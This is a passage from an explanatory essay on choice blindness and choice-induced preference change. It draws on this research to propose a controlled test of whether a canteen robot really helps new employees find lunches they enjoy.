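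Some people may therefore have noticed and said nothing. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, found strong evidence of this with photographs. Their 41 participants objected to 56% of swaps at the time, but the total rose to 92% when they later picked out the swapped pairs from a sheet. They rarely picked a pair that hadn't been swapped, so they weren't guessing. Participants' pupils also widened at swaps they reported only afterwards. Of the ten people who never objected, nine said they had thought the wrong photographs were part of the experiment. Grassi and colleagues conclude that people know their own choices better than earlier studies suggested, but a robot still can't tell from silence alone whether someone has noticed.

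Suppose there is a 50% chance that a robot has recorded a customer's favourite lunch correctly. Customers agree 98% of the time when the robot is right and, as in Wu's experiment, fail to object 91% of the time when it is wrong. Agreement raises the probability that the robot is right only from 50% to 52%. An objection is much more informative because it raises the probability that the robot is wrong from 50% to 82%.

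A person's agreement can also be sincere even though the robot caused it. *I Choose, Therefore I Like* describes an experiment in which people made a choice that was actually random. They liked the chosen option more afterwards, but only if they believed that they, rather than a computer, had chosen it.

Such effects can fade. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, had 32 people choose between faces, swapped some of their choices, and then had them rate every face without reminding them which they had chosen. On the same day, people's preference for the face they had really picked was about half as strong after a swap as it was for pairs where they had chosen without explaining why. When 25 of them rated the faces again about two weeks later, the difference had gone. But Taya and colleagues also cite a study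 in which the effects of choosing lasted more than two years, so waiting doesn't remove every influence.

Predicting people's choices accurately isn't proof either. Wu trained models to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred, after reversing some of the recorded preferences. With 10% reversed, the smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points.

### A test plan

To find out whether its canteen robot helps new employees find lunches they like, a company could randomly assign each new employee to a robot that models their learning, a robot that assumes they already know their preferences, or no help with choosing. After eight weeks, it could run the other checks in the table on all three groups.

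| Part of the test | Failure it detects | A result that would count against the robot |
|---|---|---|
| A group that explores without help | People would have learned just as much anyway | The unaided group enjoys its lunches as much by the end |
| A robot that assumes fixed preferences | Modelling the learning adds nothing | Its customers do at least as well |
| Follow-up after three months | The robot caused a liking that soon fades | Its customers drop their new favourites more often than the unaided group |
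| A week with the robot absent | Customers depend on the robot | They choose lunches they enjoy less than the unaided group does |
| Another chance to try rejected dishes | Customers gave up on a dish too early | They switch to a rejected dish more often than the unaided group |
| A record of dishes the robot never showed | The robot hid something better | Customers who try a hidden dish often prefer it to their usual lunch |

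The unaided group should also have a robot that brings whatever they order. Otherwise, any difference between the groups might come from the belief that a robot is helping. Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) told people doing a letter-recognition task that an AI was adjusting the screen, although there was no AI (*AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do*). People did better on average, even when told that the AI would make them worse.

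Before-and-after ratings can't replace the comparison group. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* explains that such ratings can show a change that never happened. Suppose a customer rates curry and soup equally and then picks the curry. Ratings are imprecise, and the choice suggests that the customer liked curry slightly more all along. Their next ratings will probably favour curry even if their taste hasn't changed.

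For the week without the robot, the company could copy the design of *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave people an AI assistant for a set of fraction problems and then removed it without warning. People who had used the assistant solved 57% of the last three problems, compared with 74% for those who had worked alone throughout.

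Part of that gap may have come from how Liu and colleagues selected participants. They excluded anyone who solved too few of the early problems, but weaker participants who had the AI could pass by copying its answers. When they repeated the experiment with a test before anyone got help, the gap shrank to six percentage points (71% against 77%). The company should likewise decide whom to include before the robot serves its first lunch. The company also needs ratings from customers after they have eaten, because there is no correct answer to check a lunch choice against.

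The company should serve each rejected dish several times and include dishes the robot never showed. It could also randomize which dishes the robot introduces first. If customers' final favourites depend heavily on that order, the robot is either locking them in or shaping their taste. Repeat servings can help distinguish the two, because a customer who was locked in should come to like the neglected dish, while one whose taste has changed may still prefer the favourite.

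To estimate regret itself, the company could ask some customers in each group to eat every dish several times and rate each serving. It can then compare their usual lunch with their best dish. The highest average rating will be partly due to luck, so the company should use half the ratings to pick the best dish and the other half to measure how good it is. The tasting could change people's preferences, so it should come after the other checks.

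The test needs many people. If customers' average ratings typically vary by 2 points on a 10-point scale, detecting a half-point difference between two groups with 80% probability takes about 250 people per group. Pandya and colleagues needed far fewer because each person played with every agent, using fresh slot machines each time. A canteen can't easily do the same, because someone who learns that they like curry in one trial will still know it in the next.
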